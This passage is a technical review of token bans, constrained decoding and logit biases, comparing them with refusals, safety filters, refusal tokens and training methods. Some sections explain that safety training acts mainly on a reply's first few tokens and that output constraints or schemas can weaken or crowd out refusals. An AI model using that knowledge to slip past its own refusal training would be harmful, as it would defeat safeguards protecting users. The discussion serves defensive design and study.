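Reddy and colleagues propose a remedy called draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first answers without the mask. It then receives the question again, together with this draft, and writes the final output under the mask. This changes only the context, not the weights or the format.

The allowed mass α rises when the model's context contains a finished solution to put into JSON. An opening brace becomes a likely next token, and the model can copy the answer when it reaches the answer field. On MATH500, the reported allowed mass rose from 0.46 to 0.82 for a 1B model, which lowers the penalty log(1/α) from 0.78 to 0.20 nats. For a 14B model, the allowed mass rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

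The method was more accurate than ordinary masking in every test. The researchers tested six models on four datasets: GSM8K, MATH500, GSM-Symbolic (word problems whose answers are formulas) and FOLIO (translating statements into formal logic). An output counted only if it was correct and in the right format. On GSM8K, the 1B model improved from 15.2% to 39.0%. The average over all 24 combinations of model and dataset rose from 32.9% to 44.0% according to the detailed results, although the paper's summary gives 43.5%.

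Lack of room to write out reasoning can't explain all of this, because the format for GSM8K and MATH500 had a "steps" field before the answer, where the model could already show its working under the mask. Small models may reason worse inside JSON than in ordinary prose. On GSM-Symbolic, however, the format allowed only a formula, and the draft raised the 14B model's accuracy from 37% to 53%.

Higher allowed mass doesn't fully explain the gain in correctness either. Allowed mass and correctness had a correlation of 0.71 across drafts, but the model with the largest rise in allowed mass didn't have the largest gain in accuracy. In the comparison with both measurements, the 1B model's allowed mass rose by 0.36 and its accuracy by 6 points, while the 1.5B model's allowed mass rose by 0.11 and its accuracy by 20 points.

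The draft seems to help mainly because it contains the answer. In the four models with published figures, the final output was right for 73% to 84% of correct drafts, but for at most 3.3% of wrong ones. Part of the gain comes from generating more tokens. When both methods had 600 tokens in total, the advantage of drafting for the 1.5B model on MATH500 shrank from 23 points to 3.

### Is the mask or the prompt to blame?

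Asking for JSON changes the prompt, which may lower accuracy even without masking. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned worse under format restrictions. The software company dottxt replied that the comparisons were unfair. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a later causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it by running the same prompt with and without a mask. They tested six open-weight models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, in four formats. Requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Of the 39 combinations with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it without the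 mask.

Reddy and colleagues ran a similar comparison on MATH500 and blamed the mask. The table gives their results as percentages. The "strict" column comes from their main experiment, which counted a correct answer in malformed JSON as wrong. Its prompt may differ slightly from the one used for the column before it.

| Model | No format requested | JSON requested | JSON requested, strict | JSON enforced |
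|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 |

Asking the 14B model for JSON lowered its score by 5 points, and enforcing JSON with a mask lowered it by another 23. Under strict scoring, the mask did not lower the score. The fair comparison depends on whether the user could have used the malformed answers.

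Mathematical notation may partly explain why the mask made almost every output valid without making more of them correct. Many MATH500 answers contain commands such as \frac, and a backslash has a special meaning in JSON, so a program can misread a correct answer unless the model doubles the backslash. Lee and colleagues found that automatic comparison on the same questions missed correct answers in some formats, which exaggerated the loss, so they had a language model judge whether answers were equivalent. Notation might also explain why about a fifth of correct drafts became wrong outputs, even though the model only had to copy the answer.

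One of Reddy and colleagues' tests fits this explanation less well. A small reasoning model scored 63.2% with no format, and 51.2% when the mask applied only to its answer, after it had finished reasoning. When a second model converted the first model's draft answer to JSON, the score was 62.6%. The first model had room to reason and the output still had to be JSON, so the mask itself may have caused some of the drop. The second model may also just have been better at writing JSON.

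Lee and colleagues suggest that much of the prompt's effect comes from shorter reasoning. Structured answers were shorter than the same model's free answers in 71% of pairs, and the median reduction across all pairs was 162 tokens. Models most often switched from a right answer to a wrong one where the length changed most. Answering freely and then reformatting in a second call was significantly better than answering in one call in 42 of 72 comparisons, and worse in two. Letting the model think first was better in 43 but worse in 11.

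Newer closed models mostly avoid the loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were slightly more accurate with a format than without, even when JSON was enforced. So was gpt-5.4-nano, as long as the format wasn't enforced. But an enforced XML grammar lowered its mathematics score by 59 points, because it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field instead of doing the calculation. With the same prompt and grammar, it scored 29.5%, while the older gpt-5-nano scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues attribute this gap to OpenAI having trained the newer model for JSON output, which didn't carry over to other grammars. Even for a fairly recent model, a mask that is harmless in one format can therefore greatly reduce accuracy in another.

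### The case that constraints help

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that a well-designed constraint on the answer can't hurt. Their proof uses the fact that masking never makes a permitted output less likely. If the prompt and the reasoning are fixed and the constraint permits the one correct answer, that answer can't lose probability, and it gains some if the mask removes any probability while generating it. The constraint also can't hurt when the sampler always takes the most likely token, because a mask never alters an output that already satisfies the constraint.

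The proof is right, but it depends on what counts as correct. Suppose the correct answer is 14 and that, after some working, a model writes 14 in valid JSON with probability 0.3, 14 in a plain sentence with probability 0.5, and 27 in valid JSON with probability 0.2. The mask removes the plain sentence, which leaves 14 with probability 0.6 and 27 with 0.4. Accuracy rises from 30% to 60% if only valid JSON counts, but falls from 80% to 60% if a person would have accepted the sentence. The "JSON requested" columns in the table above disagree in roughly this way.

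The largest gains in the paper came where few unconstrained outputs had counted as valid. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K when the software enforced JSON, because only 0.2% of its unconstrained outputs had counted as valid. Typical failures in the study contained valid JSON, but it came after a free-form explanation or inside code block markers. A few lines of code could extract the answer in either case. Qwen3.5-9B, whose unconstrained outputs were valid 98% of the time, improved only from 91.2% to 91.9%.

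More convincing gains came from constraints that encode a known property of the answer. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, so the answer always has four letters. One model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya". With a mask that requires exactly four letters, it wrote "oyaa". Llama 3 8B improved from 53.6% to 71.0% on this task, whereas enforcing JSON alone had given it no gain.

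Accuracy in these experiments still depended on whether the model could reason freely. Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.4% on GSM8K when it reasoned inside a JSON field, and 75.8% when it reasoned freely and the mask applied only to the final answer. For Qwen3.5-9B the difference was only two points. The proof doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning itself, and the results with those constraints were mixed. Making the model begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on AIME problems from 2026 by 6.6 points.

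A smaller experiment by Nguyen and colleagues comes closest to a word ban. The prompt asked whether a film review was "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask blocked both words and allowed ten substitutes, such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points in all four models, for example from 94.6% to 85.8% for Qwen3.5-4B. Renormalising preserves the odds between "Good" and "Bad", but these can differ from the odds between "Positive" and "Negative", which were a better guide to the correct answer.

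### When the constraint rejects correct answers

The constraint must permit the correct answer, but constraints for programming languages often don't. A checker that works token by token can't easily support every language feature, so it may reject valid programs.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested a TypeScript checker that enforces both syntax and types (for example, that a function expecting a number doesn't receive text). Six models with 2B to 34B parameters wrote programs for short problems, with and without the checker, and the programs were run against tests. The models passed more often without the checker in nearly every setting. At a temperature of 0.1, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one set of 159 problems without the checker and 72.3% with it. Even the share of programs that compiled fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%, partly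 because some constrained runs hit the limit of 1,000 tokens or five minutes.

The checker rejects calls to functions that the program defines later, though such calls are ordinary practice in TypeScript. In one problem, the model began to call isPalindrome before defining it. The checker blocked the rest of the name after "is", so the model completed it as isNaN, a built-in function that does something else. The program compiled but gave the wrong answer. The same distortion occurred when Lew and colleagues' model wrote "infl" and couldn't finish the word. Sampling from p* would favour programs that define the function first.

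Such programs are common. Of 4,231 programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without the checker and that compiled, the checker would have rejected 982.

Biagiola and colleagues then trained two of the models to write code that the checker accepts. This raised Qwen's constrained score on the same problems by about 5 points, to around 77%, still below the 82% it reached without the checker. Gemma-2-2B ended up with equal scores with and without the checker, but mainly because its unconstrained score had fallen by 3.7 points.

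They also tested TOML, a simple language for configuration files, where a checker can accept every valid file. With this checker, the mask improved correctness by 2.5% for a 32B model and by up to 54% for a 2B model, so the stronger model gained less. When the researchers removed features from the checker, correctness dropped by as much as 97%, so an imperfect checker can undo the benefit entirely.

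### Banning "Wait"

Reasoning models often write words such as "Wait" or "Hmm" before they recheck a step or try another approach. Much of this rechecking is redundant, so several researchers have tried banning the words.

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned 17 words, including "but", "however", "maybe" and "check". They searched each model's vocabulary for every token containing one of these words, excluded unsuitable matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh", and banned the rest. The table shows some of the results. AMC is an easier mathematics competition than AIME, and EMMA-mini is a set of questions about images.

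| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the ban | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AMC 2023 | 91.3 | 95.5 | −30% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 68.0 | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME 2025 | 59.3 | 62.7 | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 81.3 | 83.3 | −16% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 64.4 | −14% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, EMMA-mini | 34.8 | 27.5 | −60% |

The reductions in length are large and consistent, but the changes in accuracy on AIME are too small to interpret. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so with five runs per problem, a change of two points is three answers out of 150. Some of the gains may also come from shorter reasoning reaching the length limit less often, because an answer counted as wrong if its reasoning reached 32,768 tokens.

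*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) penalised a similar list of words instead of banning them, and accuracy on MATH500 hardly changed at any difficulty level. In its error analysis, failures due to excessive reflection or cut-off answers fell from 86% to 37%.

The ban works as well as it does because the model can still check its work using other words. In one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B under the ban still discarded a false solution and tested its answer in both equations. Without the ban, it worked through essentially the same algebra five times.

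This didn't hold for every model. Wang and colleagues also tested three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output. With the ban, these models lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. The researchers suspect these models depend on the exact form of the reasoning they copied. Scores on the image questions also fell, as the last row of the table shows.

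Banning the token that ends the reasoning makes the reasoning longer. Suppose a model has finished and gives this token a probability of 0.98. Under the ban, it has to continue with one of the other tokens, which together had a probability of only 0.02. The model may then find a mistake, or it may abandon a correct answer. The ban has to be temporary, since the model would otherwise never reach its answer.

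Cutting reasoning short is much riskier than banning "Wait". When Wang and colleagues also prompted models to skip their reasoning, QwQ-32B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 73.3% to 46.7%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 81.3% to 25.3%. Most of the reasoning was evidently useful, even if some of the repeated "Wait"s were not.

These models are all open-weight and date from mid-2025 or earlier, and it isn't clear whether the savings carry over to current models. If developers have since trained models to reason more concisely, there is less redundancy to remove. Outsiders can't easily test this on the leading closed models, because their reasoning is hidden and most don't accept a logit bias while they reason.

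### Learning which tokens to discourage

If a model is often wrong, moving away from its original distribution could be an improvement, although the experiments so far treat that distribution as something to protect.

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, looked for a fixed list of biases, one per token, that makes a model more accurate. The ideal correction at each step would multiply a token's probability by the chance that the text then ends in a correct answer. This is the rule for sampling from p*, with "correct" in place of "free of banned words". A fixed list can't depend on the text so far, so the researchers estimated an average for each token:

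1. Let the model answer many questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Pick random positions in the right answers and note which token the model wrote there.
3. Count each of these tokens as one divided by the probability the model had given it. A token with a 5% chance counts as 20, which makes up for how seldom the model draws it.
4. Divide each token's total by the number of positions sampled from all answers, right and wrong. Add a small constant, so that rare tokens don't get extreme values, and take the logarithm.

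With Llama-3.1-8B, the list raised accuracy on 5,000 competition mathematics problems from 30.3% to 33.1%. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but that is a gain of only three correct answers out of 45. A second list, trained to shorten answers, cut Llama's average answer from 941 tokens to 864 but had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B.

These biases are very different from bans. In the list trained for accuracy, no token's logit was more than 0.00025 below the average, and only 1.3% of the vocabulary had a bias that stood out from the rest. The gain seems to come from making a small set of tokens more likely: digits, mathematical delimiters, phrases that open a solution and a marker that ends it. Tokens that restate the question or lead into a tutorial become less likely mostly because the favoured tokens take up more of the total probability.

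The gain on the mathematics problems is large enough to be real, and it shows that a model can do better when its original distribution is changed. It is less certain how much of the gain comes from better mathematics, because answers that the scoring program couldn't extract counted as wrong, and many of the favoured tokens help a model finish in a recognisable format. Cohen and colleagues say that a fixed bias can't supply the reasoning a problem needs.

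## How do token bans compare with refusals and other ways of controlling output?

A token ban acts on spelling, while a refusal responds to what a request means. A model asked for help with a burglary can refuse with "I cannot", "Sorry, no" or a paragraph about the law, and it can refuse even when the request contains no suspicious words. A ban on "pot" removes the word from recipes, gardening advice and articles about drug policy, because the software only compares tokens and has no information about why the model was about to use the word.

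Developers train refusals into the model's weights, so refusals are part of the unmodified distribution p, like any other output, whereas a ban changes p without changing the weights. Someone who wants a ban to leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone presumably wants to keep its refusals too. Output constraints can weaken refusals, so refusals are worth retesting with the constraint in place.

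A model can also respond to the meaning of a request without refusing it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, which worked badly when the user's intent was unclear. Many questions about biology or cybersecurity have a safe general answer and a dangerous detailed one, so the newer training judges the safety of the answer instead of sorting requests into two groups. A list of banned words could hardly separate the two answers, since they would share much of their vocabulary.

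### What word lists miss and what they block by mistake

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes an early filter against toxic language for GPT-2, which sets the probability of every word on a list of profanity and slurs to zero. It also describes a gentler method, vocabulary shifting, which learns how strongly each token is associated with toxic text and adjusts that token's logit accordingly. This amounts to a fixed list of logit biases, so each token gets the same bias in every sentence.

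Word lists miss harmful text that contains none of the listed words and block harmless text that contains some. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) describes both errors in lists that developers use to clean training data, where one listed word removes a whole document. These lists miss hateful pages written in ordinary words. They also remove academic and explanatory pages that mention the listed words, and a disproportionate amount of text associated with minority identities. During generation, a mistaken match blocks only a word, but a historian still can't get an exact quotation that contains it.

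*Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) measured the effect of a word filter on Llama-2, using prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Another method was already steering the model away from toxicity as it wrote. At a middle setting of that method, adding the filter reduced the rate of toxic output from 57% to 12%. At the strongest setting, the rate was still 8%.

The filter also raised perplexity at the middle setting from 7.0 to 18.8, or about one extra nat per token. Some increase is unavoidable when the prompts invite swearing, but replacing an occasional swearword shouldn't make the whole text so much less likely. The list may have blocked ordinary words too, or the text may have degraded after a blocked word.

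### Why safety training acts on the first few tokens

A refusal can be worded in many ways, but some models nearly always start theirs with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

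These openings have a large effect even on base models, which have had no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. Starting its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced this to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary writing, people who apologise and say they can't help rarely go on to help, and the base models had learned this pattern.

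Safety training could therefore achieve much of its effect just by making such openings more likely. Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base version at each token of a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

Conditioning on a harmless reply would also change the opening most. Suppose a base model opens with an apology 10% of the time, and that 2% of those replies turn out to be harmful, compared with 99% of the rest. Under p*, the share of replies that open with an apology is

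0.1 × 0.98 / (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.92

Masking dangerous words would leave this share at 10% and act only after the model had begun to comply. For harmful content, a developer wants roughly the same shift towards short, unhelpful replies that made p* a poor target for word bans.

The exact rule, p*, would keep lowering the probability of harmful continuations throughout the reply, whereas the safety-trained chat models differed little from the base models after the opening. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons: people who write training examples don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse, and in reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with refusals is hardly ever penalised for what it would have written otherwise.

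Later training methods also affect tokens further into the reply. Qi and colleagues added training examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which increased the divergence at later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe replies at each position. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its method averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

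### A token that stands for a refusal

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3 8B on replies that each began with a special token, one for refusals and another for answers. The model learned to produce the right token first and then a matching reply. Therefore, before the model writes any of its reply, the probability of the refusal token estimates whether the request calls for a refusal.

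A developer can use this to change the refusal rate without retraining. One way is to set a threshold T and write the refusal token whenever its probability exceeds T. Another is to add a logit bias to the token. With only two such tokens, and a sampler that takes the more likely one, the two methods are equivalent when

b = log((1 − T) / T)

A threshold of 0.1, for example, has the same effect as a bias of 2.2.

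Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refusal tokens. One was for unsafe requests, and the others were for requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a person. The test had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Setting a threshold of 0.1 for two of the categories raised refusals of questions without a definite answer from 85.6% to 93.6%, and refusals of requests that treat the model as a person from 85.2% to 90.1%. Mistaken refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. Adding a bias of 4 to the same two tokens worked almost as well overall. In the version with a single refusal token, the same threshold raised mistaken refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%.

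Suppressing one category's refusal token and renormalising raises the probabilities of all other tokens by the same factor, so in most cases the suppressed category's refusals became rarer and the other categories hardly changed. Requests that treat the model as a person were an exception because they often fitted another category too. For instance, a request for stock tips also needs current prices that the model doesn't have, so the model could still refuse using another category's token.

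The special token doesn't fully determine whether the model refuses. Of 1,048 replies that began with the single refusal token, a language model acting as judge classed 29 as answers. Of 323 that began with the answer token, it classed 46 as refusals. Many of the 29 opened with a disclaimer, such as that the model has no personal opinions on climate change, and then answered. A bias therefore controls the token's probability exactly but the model's behaviour only approximately. Jain and colleagues add that users of an API shouldn't have access to these tokens.

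### When the format leaves no room for a refusal

A format constraint can remove every token a model might use to decline. Suppose a schema requires the date of a meeting, but the input is a recipe. The model might put 95% of its probability on replying that there is no meeting and spread the other 5% over possible dates. The constraint removes the 95%, and renormalising makes each date 20 times as likely, so the program receives an invented date in valid JSON.

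OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that the model may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to the schema. It suggests instructing the model to return empty values or a particular sentence in such cases. The schema must then permit those responses.

Providers report safety refusals separately. OpenAI puts them in a separate "refusal" field because they may not fit the developer's schema. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide for its Claude models, a refusal takes precedence over the schema. The reply arrives with a success code and "refusal" as the reason for stopping, and the developer still pays for the tokens. A program should therefore check for a refusal before reading the JSON.

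In masking terms, these interfaces enlarge the set of permitted outputs so that the model can still refuse. Otherwise, the refusal's probability would go to outputs that fit the schema.

Some effects of structured outputs come from the prompt as well as the mask, because Anthropic automatically adds an instruction that describes the format. Anthropic also warns that a schema field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. This affects designs like the "steps" field in Reddy and colleagues' experiments.

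Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three ways a request can fail. A separate classifier may stop the reply while the model is writing it, or the system may reject the input with an error code. The model may also write a refusal as ordinary text, which is the only one of the three outcomes that is a sample from p.

Retrying also works better for banned words than for refusals. A new sample often avoids a banned word by chance, but a refusal is caused by the request, which is the same on every attempt. Anthropic says that resending a refused request to the same model usually produces another refusal, and recommends trying a different model.

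### Instructions and filters

An instruction can shift every logit, so it isn't guaranteed to preserve either the one-step or the whole-output odds. But it lets the model plan around the rule from the beginning, for example by writing a pasta recipe that uses a pan throughout. Instructions can also include exceptions, such as allowing a word inside quotations. They are often less reliable than bans, though, as with Gemma in the Taboo test by Candussio and colleagues.

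A filter checks the text after the model has written it, and can look for words or meaning. AWS's guide *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes both. The word filter matches exact words and phrases, such as profanity or competitors' names. Other filters look for topics the developer has described, or for categories such as hate and violence. Google's software also has separate codes for blocks due to a list of terms and blocks due to safety.

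Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filtering based on meaning. For each of four categories of harm, the filter scores how likely a reply is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be. The developer chooses the level at which to block. These adjustable filters are off by default for recent models. When a filter blocks a reply, it empties the text field and gives the model no feedback.

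A filter on whole outputs preserves the relative probabilities of the outputs that pass. If the service resamples whenever an output is blocked, every user gets a sample from p*, as with rejection sampling. If it shows an error instead, some requests return no output.

With a filter that judges meaning, p* is the model's distribution over texts that the filter accepts, including any harmful ones that it misses. Redrawing can then make matters worse. Suppose that, for a certain request, 90% of a model's replies are harmful and 10% are refusals. The filter misses 5% of the harmful replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the refusals. If the service draws once and shows an error when the filter objects, the user gets a harmful reply 4.5% of the time. If it redraws until something passes, the probability is

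0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.31

Each extra draw is another chance for the filter to make a mistake. A word list avoids this risk because a program can check for exact words without error.

### Models that learn to start again

A model can also learn to recognise when its reply is unsafe and start again. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) introduced a reset token that the model can produce partway through a reply. The model then writes a new reply, and the software shows the user only the new one. Training Llama-3-8B this way reduced its share of unsafe replies from 6.1% to 1.5%, with no loss of helpfulness in the paper's tests.

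The sampler that Paech and colleagues built for overused phrases also goes back and tries again, but it needs a list of patterns to search for. The trained model can react to meaning, and the abandoned text stays in its context while it writes the replacement. It can also miss unsafe text or abandon a good answer. The method doesn't guarantee that the relative odds of safe replies stay the same, because those odds depend on what the model learned to write after a reset.

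### Training as conditioning

Reinforcement learning can, in principle, produce p* itself. A common form of it trains a model π to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖p)

where p is the model before training and β sets how strongly the penalty holds π to p. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible π is

π*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

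where r(y) is the reward for text y, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at its best when π equals π*.

If permitted texts get a reward of 0 and texts with a banned word get −c, training multiplies the probability of every forbidden text by exp(−c/β) and rescales the whole distribution once. The odds between permitted texts stay the same. As c grows, the result approaches p*.

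This is a logit bias of −c/β applied to whole texts instead of tokens. In the example with two openings, a bias of −2 reduces the share of stories that contain "time" from 50% to 12%, and a bias of −5 reduces it to 0.7%. The stories without "time" still split 10/90 between the openings.

Without the KL penalty, the objective does not reward preserving the odds. A model that always wrote the same permitted story would get the maximum reward. Korbak and colleagues say the penalty prevents this collapse.

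Training only approximates the formula, because one set of weights has to serve every prompt and the model learns little about violations that it rarely produces during training. If training did reach p*, the model would also favour short answers and salad recipes, as p* does. But it would need no extra attempts or particles at generation time, because the extra computation would have happened during training.

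### Training with the mask on

Another approach is to keep the mask and train the model to work well under it. To illustrate the problem, *GrammarRL* describes a model that would otherwise write "great" or "huge", but the grammar forbids both. The model picks "real" instead and ends up with "real disaster". After training, it writes "major success".

For each training input, the model generates three outputs by masked sampling and a fourth by beam search. A frozen copy of the original model gives each output two scores, for how likely the output is given the input and how well the copy could reconstruct the input from the output. Training needs no correct answers, because it raises the probability of outputs that score better than the others in their group, and it penalises drift from the frozen copy.

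Both scores use probabilities from before the mask. After masking, text can have a high probability even if the model originally gave it a very low one, as with 00000 in the five-digit grammar.

The researchers tested trained Llama models with 1B to 8B parameters on three tasks and compared each with its untrained version. When both versions always chose the most likely permitted token, the trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average. On translation into glosses, the written labels for signs in a sign language, training raised the 8B model's score from 61.1 to 75.4. On finding names in text, training raised its score from 75.2 to 78.7, but the untrained model reached 85.7 with beam search.

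Both scores were necessary. Training the 1B model only to produce likely outputs lowered its result on classifying research abstracts from 38.4 to 28.8, which is more evidence that likely text isn't always good. The method deliberately changes the odds between permitted outputs to favour those that keep the information in the input. It also needs training again for each new grammar, so it is a poor fit for a word list that changes every week.

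Training on text sampled with a mask requires accounting for the mask when computing token probabilities. Suppose top_p leaves 75% of the probability at some step and the sampler picks a token with an original probability of 0.30. Renormalising raised that token's probability to 0.40 when it was sampled. If the training software then computes the probability without the mask, it gets 0.30, so the model appears to have become less likely to write the token even though it hasn't changed. Over ten such tokens, the error multiplies to a factor of about 18.

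DeepSeek's technical report for its V3.2 model (2025) describes a remedy called "Keep Sampling Mask". The software stores the mask from each generation step and reapplies it when computing probabilities for training. DeepSeek found that combining this with top_p helped the model stay in one language. Anyone who trains a model with a word ban switched on would also need to store and reapply the mask.

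| Method | Reacts to | Odds between permitted texts | Can violations get through? | To add a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| token ban | spelling | kept at each step only | in other spellings | edit the list |
| instruction | meaning | no guarantee | yes | edit the prompt |
| filter with redrawing | either | kept exactly | those the filter misses | edit the filter |
| trained backtracking | meaning | no guarantee | yes | retrain |
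| KL-penalised training | whatever earns reward | kept, if training is perfect | yes | retrain |
| GrammarRL | grammar and its two scores | changed on purpose | no, if the output finishes | retrain |

### Three cases

Suppose a shop's chatbot must never name a certain competitor, and the name appears in 0.5% of its replies. Almost any method works here, because masked sampling changes the probability of any event by at most half a percentage point compared with p*, and redrawing takes 1.005 attempts on average. If the name spans several tokens, redrawing is better, because checking the finished text catches every listed spelling without blocking other words.

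Redrawing replies until one omits the competitor's name works poorly when a customer asks about that competitor. If 98% of replies to the question contain the name, redrawing takes 50 attempts on average, and the reply that finally passes may be evasive or wrong. An instruction works better here, such as telling the model to say that it can't discuss other shops.

A long list of clichés is harder to keep out of stories. If each token has a 0.5% chance of starting one, only one story in 150 reaches 1,000 tokens without any. Redrawing whole stories until one has no clichés would be slow, and both redrawing and KL-penalised training would favour short stories and subjects that tend to involve few clichés. Banning the first token of every phrase is worse, because it ruined the stories in Paech and colleagues' test.

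An instruction is the easiest thing to try, though it may not suppress every phrase on a long list. For the phrases that remain, backtracking with a soft ban changes the wording where they occur and still allows a cliché when the user asks for one. Training the phrases out with a method such as FTPO probably makes sense for a service that writes thousands of stories a day, since backtracking would slow down every story.

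No list of words defines a class of harmful content, such as instructions for making weapons. The main protection has to come from training the model to refuse or give a safe partial answer, and from a filter that classifies replies by their meaning. The filter should block a reply rather than redraw it, for the reason given above.

A filter's threshold must be chosen carefully. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and the filter catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then blocks 95 harmful replies and 99 harmless ones, so about half of its blocks are mistakes. A stricter threshold would catch more of the five harmful replies it missed, but would also block more harmless ones. A token ban can still remove a few slurs from a children's game, where the words themselves are the problem and nobody needs to quote them.
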